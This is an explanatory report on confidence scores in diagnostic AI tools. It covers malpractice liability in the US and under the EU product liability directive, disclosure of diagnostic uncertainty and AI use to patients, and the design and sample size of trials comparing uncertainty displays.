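Hindsight could make a high AI score seem more damning than it was at the time. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out to a jury. An AI's mark on the image would point it out from the start, and *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on their images. A "90%" beside the mark could make the miss look even less excusable, although the radiologist may have correctly dismissed many similar marks.

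No experiment seems to have varied the score, so this is all reasoning about how jurors might respond. In the closest recent study, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 US participants divided fault among a victim, the organisation that deployed a generative AI system, its user and the AI itself. A third of them gave the AI some of the blame. When the researchers explained that the AI couldn't legally bear fault, that blame often moved to the victim or the user. If medical jurors reason similarly, some of the blame for a misleading score could fall on the doctor who used the tool.

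### What US law asks of the doctor

In the US, a patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the doctor owed them a duty, breached it and thereby caused an injury. Mello explains in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* that the usual test for a breach has been whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonable colleague in the same specialty would have given. In 2024, the Restatement, an influential summary of US malpractice law, described the standard as care that similar providers regard as competent. It specifies that doctors can't defend poor care by showing that many colleagues provide the same care.

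This distinction could matter if most radiologists ignore confidence scores. Under the older standard, a radiologist who also ignored them could claim to have followed normal practice, but under the newer one, a court could still find that competent radiologists would have paid attention to them. Participants in the *Nature Health* experiment were told to consider the care "ordinarily used by radiologists", which is closer to the older standard.

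Under either standard, an AI's output doesn't replace the doctor's judgement. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 US physicians about an imagined AI tool that recommended drugs. One had testified in a malpractice case where a doctor was held liable for a patient's injury after consulting a colleague and departing from professional guidelines. This physician expected courts to treat an AI's advice the same way. On that view, a high score wouldn't excuse a doctor for following advice that competent colleagues would have rejected.

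A patient must also show that the breach caused the harm. If the radiologist in the stroke case had reported the bleed, the treating doctor would presumably have withheld t-PA. Causation is harder to prove for a cancer found several months late, because the patient might have died anyway. Mello adds that when nobody can see how an AI reached its output, it is hard to prove that a doctor was unreasonable to accept or reject it. A recorded score could make that easier, since both sides would have a specific figure to argue about.

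Mello advises healthcare providers to record the tool's inputs, output and version, and the reasons for accepting or rejecting its recommendation. A note such as "AI flag, 30%; bright spot unchanged from last year's scan, consistent with calcium" would show a jury why the radiologist overrode the tool. If the record contains only the score, lawyers will later have to argue about the radiologist's reasons.

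The physicians interviewed by Mansi and colleagues weren't sure what their interactions with an AI tool would mean in court. They understood that their clicks to acknowledge certain drug warnings in electronic records count as documentation, but they didn't know whether opening an AI explanation or ticking a feedback box would count too. One physician wanted to correct the tool's mistakes but worried about a later lawsuit: "I don't know how this all goes down." Another would email the medical director about an error instead of using the built-in feedback feature.

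That caution could make the scores less accurate, because developers need to learn about errors to correct a tool's calibration. It is also a reason for hospitals to tell doctors which clicks they record and why. The interviews are limited evidence of what doctors would do, since they used a mock-up and were about prescribing, not diagnosis.

### Developers and hospitals

Mello uses a fictional case to show how responsibility could be shared. A hospital's AI tool checks patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis and alerts a nurse if the predicted risk reaches 25%. Before the hospital adopted the tool, nurses screened every patient at the start of each shift. The tool sends no alert for Mr Park, whose vital signs are unusual because of his other conditions and recent surgery, and he dies of sepsis.

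If Mr Park's predicted risk was 24%, the nurse could not have told him apart from a patient at 1%. His family could blame the nurse for not watching him more closely. They could also ask why the hospital dropped the old screening, what it told nurses about the tool's weaknesses, and who chose the 25% cut-off. Displaying the 24% would have warned the nurse, but also made it harder for the nurse to claim not to have known the risk.

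US hospitals can generally be liable both for their employees' negligence and for their own, such as adopting a tool without training staff to use it. Mello recommends that hospitals ask how similar the patients in the developer's training data were to their own patients. She also recommends that they negotiate for help with monitoring and for indemnification, under which the developer would cover certain legal costs. A hospital that knows a tool's scores are too high for its patients but keeps displaying them would have a weak defense if sued.

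Developers can be liable for inadequate warnings as well as defective design. For drugs and devices used by doctors, US law generally lets the maker warn the doctor, who is expected to pass on what the patient needs to know. Patients can also bring separate claims that they were not properly informed. Mello notes that courts may not treat AI as a product, and that it is unclear whether developers owe patients a duty when a clinician makes the final decision.

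A low score on a doubtful result is a more useful warning than a general notice that "AI can make mistakes". But a patient who sues over a missing score would usually have to show that seeing the score would have changed the doctor's decision. That would be difficult, because in experiments on confidence displays, clinicians often didn't respond to scores in a way that improved their diagnoses.

The American Medical Association wants doctors, developers and healthcare organisations each to be accountable for their part in clinical AI (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The Association's position doesn't bind courts.

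### The EU's new product liability rules

EU law is clearer about developers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't negligent. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. Two hospitals could therefore use similar tools under different rules for some years.

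The patient still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed bleed doesn't prove a defect, since no tool finds every bleed. Courts must consider how the product was presented, including its instructions, so a score that is far too high could count against the developer.

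A low score or a disclaimer won't necessarily protect the developer. In the directive's introductory notes, the European Union states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The notes also treat some misuse as foreseeable, such as misuse caused by a machine operator's loss of concentration. A patient's lawyer could argue that accepting an AI's answer without checking it is foreseeable too, given the extensive research on automation bias. No court seems to have decided that question.

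Several other provisions could help patients who sue over an AI tool:

- **Evidence.** A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include recorded scores and calibration tests. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Technical complexity.** If proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the patient has shown that it is likely. The developer can try to rebut this.
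- **The doctor's mistakes.** If a defective tool and a careless doctor both contributed to the harm, the doctor's share doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. The developer may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital under national law.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. A patient whose only losses are a few days of worry and the cost of an unnecessary scan would therefore usually have no claim under it.

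National law still governs claims against doctors, which generally depend on fault. In Romania, for example, a patient must show harm, fault and a causal link between the radiologist's actions and the harm, according to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while centre-right members say the AI Act is enough.

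### Why there are so few cases

Mello finds little evidence so far of claims related to medical software, and notes that few negligent injuries of any kind lead to claims. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, most US malpractice cases end in a private settlement, and those that reach court can take years. No published judgment seems to address what a recorded confidence score shows about a doctor's care.

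More cases are likely, because diagnosis is already the main source of claims against radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of almost 400,000 cases, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Earlier imaging technologies also took time to reach the courts. In Berlin's data from the Chicago area, the first lawsuit came more than 10 years after the introduction of ultrasound, 8 years after CT and 4 years after MRI.

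The EU directive requires member states to publish final appeal judgments in cases brought under it, and requires the Commission to collect them in a public database. Those judgments should show how courts treat confidence scores as evidence against developers. They will be less informative about how juries view doctors, because judges decide most such cases in Europe.

### Defensive testing

Liability can affect patients even when doctors don't lose a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, who worked on both mock-jury experiments, says in Penn State's account that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face anxiety and follow-up tests as a result. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study described the same pressure.

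The earlier threshold formula, which gave 20% for a harm of 1 and a benefit of 4, shows how this could change a decision. Suppose the doctor also fears being sued for a missed diagnosis, and gives this a weight of 5. The doctor's threshold becomes:

1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5) = 10%

Doctors would now treat patients with a probability between 10% and 20%, even though treatment does these patients more harm than good on average. The same reasoning applies to burdensome tests. If a doctor fears a lawsuit mainly when an AI flag is on record, each false flag can lead to extra testing, and most of RAPID ICH's flags at the Danish hospital were false.

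A well-calibrated low score might reduce this pressure by giving the radiologist a recorded reason to dismiss a flag. The false discovery rate had a similar effect in the brain bleed experiment. But a high score could increase the pressure, and a radiologist who doesn't trust jurors to understand probabilities might order a test regardless of the score.

Developers can also act defensively to avoid liability. In an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservations 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, since a harmful drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit, while patients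 and the health system pay for unnecessary tests.

Access to the chatbot raised the share of visits that included a test by 2.7 percentage points, from 23%, and lowered the share with a prescription by 4.6 points, from 87%. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it, so the estimated effect on testing among users was much larger, about 16 points. Total spending didn't change. Some of the extra tests may have been useful. The experiment varied access to the chatbot, not its caution, so it can't show how much of the increase came from liability concerns.

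Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that some doctors want legal protection from AI's mistakes. This protection could make them more willing to dismiss a doubtful AI flag. But if it covered every doctor who followed an AI recommendation, it would give them another reason to agree with the tool. Protecting doctors who recorded a sound reason for their decision, whether or not they agreed with the AI, would avoid that problem.

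## Informed consent and what patients are told

A note in the record can show a court why a doctor overrode an AI flag, but what the doctor should have told the patient is a question of informed consent, the duty to give patients the information they need before they agree to treatment. Courts developed this duty in cases about operations and childbirth, and it doesn't fit doubt about a diagnosis well. Most of the newer rules about AI don't address that doubt.

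### What a reasonable patient would want to know

The leading US case is *Canterbury v. Spence*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1972. A surgeon had operated on a 19-year-old's spine without mentioning that about 1% of such operations cause paralysis. The court asked whether the risk was material, meaning that it would probably have mattered to a reasonable patient in the same situation when deciding about the treatment. Most US courts at the time asked what doctors customarily disclosed. The court left it to a jury to decide whether a 1% risk of paralysis was material.

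The UK equivalent is the Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). A pregnant woman with diabetes had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention it, believing that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean, and the baby was badly injured. The court adopted a similar test and extended it to risks that the doctor knows, or should know, would matter to the particular patient. It added that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages" and that "bombarding" a patient with technical information doesn't fulfil the duty. Patients can also choose not to hear about risks, and a doctor may withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health.

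There is therefore no fixed probability above which a doctor must tell a patient about a risk. In the example of 1,000 head scans, 0.6% of unflagged patients have a bleed. That risk might matter little to someone staying in hospital but a great deal to someone going home alone to a remote house.

Under the *Canterbury* rule, a patient who sues over an undisclosed risk must show that the risk caused harm and that a prudent person who knew about it would probably have refused the treatment. A patient who learns later that AI helped read a scan would struggle to show either. A patient sent home without being told that scans can miss a bleed might have a better argument, but a court would have to extend the rule, which was written for people who accept a treatment.

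### From treatment to diagnosis

The *Montgomery* judgment separates two parts of a doctor's job. Considering which investigations or treatments are possible is a matter of professional skill. Discussing the recommended treatment, its alternatives and their risks is advice, and the materiality test applies only to the advice. The Incorporated Council of Law Reporting's *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2024) sets out the test for negligence in diagnosis, which is whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did. (A court can reject that opinion in the rare case where it doesn't stand up to logic.)

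The McCulloch case shows how much this leaves to the doctor. A cardiologist saw a 39-year-old man admitted with chest pain and wrote in his notes, "I am not certain where to go for a diagnosis from here." She didn't suggest an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, because he was no longer in pain and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died four days later. His family argued that she should have told him the drug was an option.

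The court disagreed. According to the summary of the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a doctor first reaches a diagnosis, which may be provisional, and then decides which treatments are reasonable. If responsible medical opinion supports ruling out six of ten possible treatments, the doctor has to discuss only the other four. The family's claim was about the drug, so the case didn't decide whether the cardiologist should have told her patient that she was unsure of his diagnosis. Guildhall Chambers' *Informed consent* (2026) still lists *Montgomery* and *McCulloch* among the key decisions.

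A Wisconsin court went further in the case of Thomas Jandre, whose doctor had diagnosed Bell's palsy, a facial weakness, without telling him about a test that could have ruled out a stroke. Justia's *Jandre v. Physicians Ins. Co. of Wis* reports that the diagnosis wasn't negligent but the failure to mention the test was. As the Wisconsin Law Journal (2012) explains, doctors diagnose Bell's palsy by excluding other causes, so the remaining doubt was part of the diagnosis. The state legislature soon narrowed the duty. Since 2013, Wisconsin doctors have had to disclose only what a reasonable physician would, and they needn't discuss alternatives for conditions they haven't included in the diagnosis.

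Doubt about a diagnosis can still be material when treatment depends on it. If a scan may have missed a bleed, that possibility is part of the risk of t-PA, a stroke drug that can worsen bleeding. A doctor who tells the patient only the drug's usual risk understates the danger. The argument for disclosure is weaker when no treatment follows, although the *Canterbury* court included the likely results of going untreated among the topics to discuss.

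### Whether to disclose doubt about a diagnosis

Professional guidance sets a higher standard than the courts do. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, says doctors should tell patients when a diagnosis is uncertain. *Creating and administering video vignettes for a study* points out that the guidance doesn't explain how to do this.

Cox and colleagues used the video experiment mentioned earlier, *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients*, to test whether the public prefers doctors to acknowledge uncertainty. Each of the 111 participants saw two versions of a consultation about a headache or a change in bowel habit, and the doctor acknowledged uncertainty in only one. Seventy-one (64%, 95% confidence interval 55 to 73%) preferred that version, even though it raised worry by 1.14 points on a ten-point scale. Trust, perceived competence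 and the intention to return if symptoms got worse didn't differ significantly between the versions.

The researchers conclude that doctors should err on the side of telling patients. Being told made people only slightly more worried, and some of those who worried more still wanted to know. Doctors who decide case by case have to guess who wants the information, and in the experiment neither education nor a general dislike of uncertainty predicted people's preferences. Wrong guesses could leave some groups of patients less informed than others.

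The main difficulty is that the other 40 people preferred to hear less. Doctors can address this by asking patients how much detail they want, which *Montgomery* allows. The participants were also unusually old and well educated, with two-thirds aged 50 or over and three-quarters holding a degree. The experiment also did not show that candour brings people back to hospital in time, partly because most participants said they would return anyway. The case for disclosure therefore rests on what patients prefer and are entitled to know, not on a proven health benefit.

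### AI's involvement, its error rate and the result itself

When AI has contributed to a diagnosis, "telling the patient" could mean several things:

| What the patient learns | Example for a flagged scan | What the patient could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI was involved | "Software helped us read your scan." | Ask about it or object |
| How often the AI is wrong | "Of every 100 scans it flags, 68 show no bleed." | Judge how seriously to take the flag |
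| How uncertain this result is | "We can't yet tell if this spot is blood or calcium." | Decide about another scan, or know when to come back |

If the flag is the only information available, the error rate also gives the uncertainty of the patient's result, a 32% chance of a bleed. Once a radiologist has looked at the scan, the patient's chance can be very different from that figure. For example, a radiologist who recognises an old calcium deposit may put it far below 32%, and telling the patient only the error rate would then cause needless alarm.

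Most surveys cover only the AI's involvement. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites recent US figures showing that 60% of adults would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified. Psychiatric News' *Majority of Patients Want to Know if AI* (2024) reports on a survey by Platt and colleagues, who found a greater desire to be notified about AI than an earlier survey had found for the use of health records or tissue samples. They conclude that the remaining question is "when and how" to notify. Other surveys measure trust. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 43.6% of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis, but this doesn't show what they would want a doctor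 to tell them.

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, came closer to testing how patients respond to error rates. They showed 340 US patients pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and asked which they preferred. Four kinds of information each made patients 14–19% more likely to trust the device: regulatory approval, high accuracy, checking by a healthcare provider, and an advantage over usual care. Information about data privacy and how safety problems are handled had less effect.

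Patients in this experiment responded to accuracy. But the labels gave it as separate shares of correct results for people with and without the condition, which can mislead someone who has just received an alert. If both shares were 95% and 1% of wearers had atrial fibrillation, only 16% of alerts would be correct. None of the eight kinds of information tested covered the uncertainty of one person's result.

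### When disclosure lowers trust

Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, found that mentioning a doctor's use of AI reduced people's trust in the doctor and their intention to seek help. The effect was similar across age, gender, education and political party. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* adds that the experiment had 1,762 participants, and that trust was highest when the doctor explicitly didn't use AI and lowest when the doctor used it "extensively". It also describes an experiment by Longoni and colleagues in which 40% of people signed up for a free stress diagnosis when a human would make it and 26% when a computer would, although the stated accuracy was the same.

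These results can support arguments for or against telling patients about AI. If a fact changes whether people seek care, they attach significance to it, which is close to the legal definition of material. But if the AI makes the diagnosis more accurate, a notice that drives patients away could harm them. Longoni's result also suggests that adding an accuracy figure wouldn't fully solve the problem. A fuller explanation, including who checks the AI, might reduce trust less than a bare mention. Neither Chen and Cui nor Zhu's team compared such an explanation with not mentioning the AI at all.

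### How much to say about the AI

The simplest policy is to tell patients whenever AI informs a diagnosis. The best argument for it is that patients can't ask about AI they don't know was used. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) describes concerns that these systems can be biased against some groups and that users often can't see how they reach their outputs. A patient from a poorly represented group has good reason to want a second look, but has to know about the AI to request one. Donahue, in *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning*, argues that disclosure serves both people who like AI and people who would rather avoid it. Mello lists a more practical argument, that the use of AI will come out anyway if there is a lawsuit. The policy's weakness is that if software reads nearly every scan, the notice will become one more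 line on a form, and patients who object may have no alternative.

Mello, Char and Xu proposed a more selective approach in *JAMA* in 2025. A hospital would ask for consent, simply tell the patient, or do neither, depending on the risk of physical harm and whether the patient could do anything useful with the information, such as opting out or changing their behaviour. The risk depends on both the severity of an error and the chance that it reaches the patient. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they reason that disclosing every tool could overwhelm patients and erode trust, and that hospitals should be open about their use of AI even when they don't discuss it with individual patients.

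This approach saves patients' attention for information that could protect them. Software that only changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans gives the patient little to act on. If a negative AI result contributes to a decision to send a patient with a headache home, that patient can watch for symptoms. However, the hospital decides what counts as useful, and it may not think of everything a patient would do, such as paying for a second opinion. The framework also leaves out the uncertainty of the patient's own result. Mello recommends disclosing six things about the tool and its use, including its function, the clinician's role and how the organisation monitors performance.

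Rose, quoted by Kusterbeck in Relias Media, uses a similar sliding scale. Rose would seek formal consent if an AI makes decisions without a human or would significantly change the treatment plan, but might not notify patients whose care stays the same.

There is also a serious case for treating AI like other aids that doctors don't usually mention to patients. Mello, Char and Xu acknowledge that these include automatic heart-tracing readers and online reference summaries, though both affect treatment. Patients may care about the doctor's judgement but not how the doctor reached it. In Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London argue that some features of care, such as sterile practice in an operating room, shouldn't depend on individual consent. Patients can't inspect an algorithm any more than they can inspect a steriliser. A patient's signature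 doesn't make an unsafe tool safer, so the hospital should stop using it.

That is a strong reason not to rely on consent forms, but a weaker reason to tell patients nothing. Programs that read heart tracings have themselves led to wrong diagnoses and unnecessary drugs, as in the study of atrial fibrillation mentioned earlier. And a doctor who says nothing about the software can still tell the patient that the result is doubtful.

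Chia, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Direct-to-Consumer AI Health Services*, propose "Precision Consent" for apps that people use without a doctor, in which the AI tailors its warnings to the user. They examine DermAssist, a skin app that Google offered from 2021 to 2024. Its website warned that the app "does not provide a medical diagnosis", but Google's announcement described its AI as just as accurate as US dermatologists. Darker skin was under-represented in the training data, so the accuracy claim could be true overall and still mislead some users. A tailored warning could tell someone with dark skin that the app was trained on few images of skin like theirs, and spare other users a long list of risks that don't apply to them.

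Chia and colleagues also cite a pilot study in which 54% of patients with a benign skin lesion and a low-risk rating would have cancelled their doctor's appointment. Those patients would have been right to feel reassured, but someone with a missed cancer would see the same rating and might also cancel.

Developers have the least data on the groups that most need a tailored warning, so they may know that a tool's accuracy is doubtful for those groups without knowing how low it is. Users may also ignore the warning. In the kidney cancer experiments by Recchia and colleagues, telling people that a tool was "less well tested" on patients like them hardly changed their trust in it.

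A hospital could reasonably publish a list of its AI tools, follow the approach of Mello, Char and Xu in deciding when to tell patients about them, and leave tailored warnings to apps. It needs a separate rule for telling patients about doubt in a result. If a doctor can't tell whether a spot is blood, the patient has the same reason to know about that doubt whether a person or a program noticed the spot first.

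### Disclosure laws and rights to explanation

US consent law doesn't generally require doctors to mention AI. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says there are exceptions, such as when the patient asks or when the AI's role is material to a decision about surgery or treatment. She adds that there is little case law.

Some states have passed specific laws:

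- **California.** Assembly Bill 3030 requires healthcare providers to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. Assembly Bill 489 bars AI tools from falsely suggesting that their output comes from a human doctor. Neither law covers a radiologist who uses software to help read a scan.
- **Texas.** Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review its output and disclose its use. House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure by the time the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

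The Texas laws would cover the head scan, but a provider could comply by saying only that it uses AI. None of these four laws requires the provider to disclose an error rate or say how uncertain the result is.

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes the EU AI Act as giving patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of recommendations shaped by high-risk systems, but the individual right, in Article 86, applies only to systems listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency patient triage, but most diagnostic software counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act, as a medical device. Many patients may therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

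The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a different gap because Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a clinician usually makes the final decision about a diagnosis. Ankolekar points out that the human oversight meant to protect patients may also weaken their claim to an explanation. A clinician who accepts every AI result without checking could still count as the decision-maker.

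Neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation of a medical result should contain. Ankolekar suggests covering the recommendation, the system's confidence in it and what that means in practice, the main limitations, and the alternatives. Of the proposals and laws described here, this proposal comes closest to telling patients how uncertain their own result is. Ankolekar would judge an explanation by whether patients can then answer questions about those points, which is a better test than a signed form.

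### A statement for a flagged patient

Suppose the software flags a scan at the hospital where 5% of scans show a bleed, and the radiologist can't tell whether a bright spot is blood or calcium. The statement below mentions the AI briefly, gives its error rate as a count of people, and is mostly about the uncertainty and what happens next. It names the possible causes because parents in the earlier experiment responded better to that than to "I'm not sure" alone.

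The number would have to come from the hospital's own records. Where 20% of scans show a bleed, it would be 69 in 100 and not 32. If the radiologist's reading pointed clearly one way, the doctor should leave the number out, because it would no longer describe this patient. Nobody has tested this wording with patients:

> "There's a small bright spot on your scan. It could be bleeding or a harmless deposit of calcium, and we can't tell which yet. Software that helps us read scans marked the spot, and the radiologist then looked at it closely. Of every 100 people the software flags here, about 32 have a bleed and 68 don't. I'd like you to stay so that we can repeat the scan in a few hours. Tell us straight away if your headache gets worse, or if you feel sleepy, confused or weak. Can you tell me in your own words what we're looking for, and what you'd do if you felt worse?"

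## How to trial an uncertainty display

No published trial seems to have compared the main ways of showing a diagnostic tool's uncertainty to doctors treating real patients. Gray and colleagues found only one tool in 130 whose developers had tested its uncertainty output. Many experiments on confidence displays also changed something else at the same time. A better trial would use the same AI model in every group and change only what the clinician sees.

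### One model, five displays

Take the breathless smoker again, with a 55% probability of heart failure, 30% of lung disease and 15% of poor fitness. Five groups of doctors could see that result in different forms:

| Group | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| No confidence | "Heart failure" |
| Percentage | "Heart failure: 55%" |
| Frequency | "Of 100 patients like this one, 55 have heart failure" |
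| Prediction set | "Heart failure or lung disease. Lists like this contain the true diagnosis for 90% of patients" |
| Abstention | "No answer: too uncertain" (whenever the top probability is below 60%) |

The percentage and the frequency statement give the same information, so a difference between those two groups would come from the format. The prediction set also names a second diagnosis. If doctors did better with it, the reason might be the reminder about lung disease rather than the expression of doubt. A sixth group could see the two most likely diagnoses in order, with no statement of confidence, to help separate these effects.

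Abstention complicates the scoring. Doctors can't follow wrong advice that the tool withholds, so a count of "wrong advice followed" would drop the difficult cases from the group whose tool can abstain and keep them in the others. Researchers can avoid this by recording the tool's top answer for every case, including answers that some doctors never see, and counting how often each group's final diagnosis matches that answer when it is wrong and when it is right.

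### Why a comparison with no AI can't answer the question

Suppose doctors working alone are right 75% of the time. The tool's suggestion raises their accuracy to 82%, but a confusing percentage displayed beside the suggestion lowers it to 79%. A trial comparing the whole tool with no AI would show a gain of 4 points, and the developers would keep the percentage even though it lowers accuracy.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed 21 pictures of eardrums, then immediately diagnosed them again with invented AI probabilities, which pointed to the wrong diagnosis for three of the pictures. Everyone saw the probabilities in the second round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the probabilities from the effect of the suggested diagnosis or of a second look.

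Some comparisons of AI with existing methods also leave out wrong advice. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) found six eligible studies of AI in remote consultations. In one, 121 healthcare providers assessed sore throats using either AI or a familiar clinical score. All the AI advice was correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether any version of the display protected people from AI errors.

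### Counting both kinds of mistake

The main outcomes should be how often clinicians follow the tool when it is wrong and how often they reject it when it is right. Overall accuracy can hide a change in both. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers on 1,000 cases and is wrong on 100 of them:

| Per 1,000 cases | No confidence shown | Percentage shown |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool when it was wrong | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
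| Rejected the tool when it was right | 45 of 900 | 55 of 900 |
| Wrong decisions | 85 | 85 |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 91.5% |

Showing the percentage cuts overreliance by a quarter. Underreliance rises by only 1.1 percentage points, but that cancels the whole benefit because the tool is right far more often than wrong.

Something close to this happened in a completed trial. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 US pharmacists to check whether photographs of pills matched the prescribed drug. Half saw the AI's findings as checkmarks. The other half also saw a histogram of the probabilities behind them. The model and the images were the same for both groups, and 18 of the 100 recommendations were wrong. The published percentages imply these counts:

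| Pharmacists' decisions | Checkmarks only | Checkmarks and histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 52 of 270 (19%) | 38 of 270 (14%) |
| Rejected right advice | 34 of 1,230 (2.8%) | 66 of 1,230 (5.4%) |
| Correct overall | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram helped protect against bad advice to approve the wrong drug, but the direct evidence for that is thin. The tool wrongly approved only two of the images, so each group of 15 pharmacists made 30 such decisions. They caught the mistake in 25 with the histogram and 23 without it. Pharmacists with the histogram also rejected more of the wrong drugs that the tool had correctly flagged (317 of 330, against 303 without it), but in groups this small, a few cautious pharmacists could have produced much of the difference.

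The balance would also change in a real pharmacy, where errors are much rarer. The model is normally right about 98.5% of the time, and the researchers chose images it got wrong. Suppose 15 in 1,000 prescriptions contained the wrong drug and pharmacists behaved as they did in the experiment. The histogram would then cause about 49 extra unnecessary rejections per 1,000 prescriptions and prevent about 0.65 dispensing errors, or roughly 75 unnecessary rejections for each error prevented. That may be worthwhile if a rejection takes a minute and the error could kill someone. Researchers who include extra errors should report this kind of recalculation, because the accuracy they measure applies only to their own mix of cases.

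### Other outcomes

Few studies measure enough to explain their results. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 13 analysed right and wrong advice separately, but only two reported agreement with wrong advice as an outcome. Just five measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together.

Measuring **diagnostic accuracy** requires a reference diagnosis that doesn't depend on the display. If a low score leads doctors to order more scans, they will find more of the tool's errors in those patients, and the tool will appear to be wrong more often in that group. Every patient should therefore have the same follow-up. Where that isn't possible, a panel that doesn't know which display the doctor saw can decide on the final diagnosis.

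The number of **further tests** can rise even when the advice is good. In the sore throat experiment, providers requested confirmatory tests for negative cases at an average rate of 0.30 with the clinical score, and 0.45 or 0.51 with two versions of the AI's explanation. A test can be the right response to doubt, so the trial should count how many tests doctors ordered and how many of those were justified. Ba Srada and colleagues found no study showing that AI reduced unnecessary referrals, as judged by an independent standard.

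**Review time** is hard to interpret by itself. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines of diseased areas on spine scans, with and without the uncertainty shown. The uncertainty display cut the average review from 45 to 39 seconds and raised trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5. These changes would be welcome if the physicians moved quickly through the good outlines and stopped at the bad ones, but worrying if they just checked less. A trial can distinguish the two by reporting time separately for right and wrong outputs, and for high and low confidence.

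Reported trust and behaviour can even move in opposite directions. The pharmacists who saw the histogram reported more trust in the tool but rejected its correct advice more often.

Researchers can test patients' understanding by asking them after the consultation how likely they think the diagnosis is and what would make them come back. They can then compare the first answer with the tool's probability and the second with the doctor's instructions.

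**Harm** includes missed or delayed diagnoses, unnecessary treatment and complications from extra tests. Serious harm should be rare, so a trial of realistic size probably couldn't show that one display causes less of it than another. An independent committee should still review these events during the trial and be able to stop it.

### How many clinicians

Suppose clinicians follow 40% of the tool's wrong advice, and the researchers hope a display will lower this to 30%. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of wrong-advice cases needed in each group is about:

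7.85 × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70] ÷ (0.40 − 0.30)² = 353

This assumes 353 independent decisions. Decisions by one clinician tend to resemble each other, since some people defer to software more than others. If each clinician judges 20 wrong-advice cases and the correlation between those decisions is 0.05, the number must grow by a factor of:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

That makes about 690 cases, or 35 clinicians per group. If the tool errs in 10% of cases, each clinician must read about 200 cases to see 20 errors.

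The correlation is a guess until someone measures it, and if it is 0.2, the trial would need 85 clinicians per group. Testing five displays with 35 clinicians each would take 175 people. Four of the displays would be compared with the no-confidence group, and each comparison could produce a false finding by chance. Dividing the significance level by four to allow for this raises the total to 245 clinicians.

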